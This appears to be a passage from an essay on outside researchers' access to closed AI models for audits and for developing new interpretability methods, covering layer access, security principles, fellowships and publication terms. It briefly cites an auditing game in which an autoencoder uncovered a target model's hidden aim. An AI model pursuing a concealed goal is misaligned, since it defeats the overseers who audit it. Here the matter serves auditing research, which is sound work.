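An auditor usually starts with a question, such as whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities, and a list of established tests. The company can work out which layers, versions and documents those tests require and give the auditor access to them for a few weeks. Confidentiality is acceptable because a regulator or the company can act on the findings even if the public never sees the details.

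Someone inventing a method often can't say in advance what access they will need. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game, for example, an autoencoder for one layer revealed the target's hidden aim, while one for a later layer did not. An outsider with approval for a single layer might have picked the later one and concluded that the method didn't work. They would have had to apply again each time they changed their plan.

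Hurel and colleagues recommend security principles such as granting only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date. These are reasonable for audits but awkward for this kind of research. "Minimally sufficient access" has the same weakness, because nobody knows what access an experiment will need before it has been designed. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest giving some researchers continuing access instead of having them apply for one project at a time.

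Companies can also bring outsiders in temporarily. Fraser-Taliente, for example, developed a new method, natural language autoencoders, in the Anthropic Fellows Program. But the company chooses the fellows, and a fellow who hopes for a permanent job has a reason not to embarrass it.

Most early work on a method doesn't need a closed model. Researchers can test and debug their code on open models such as Qwen or Gemma, then ask a company to run the finished version on Claude or GPT. The company would have to accept code for methods its reviewers have never seen, keep the model version available until others have repeated the experiment, and allow the researchers to publish even if the method fails.
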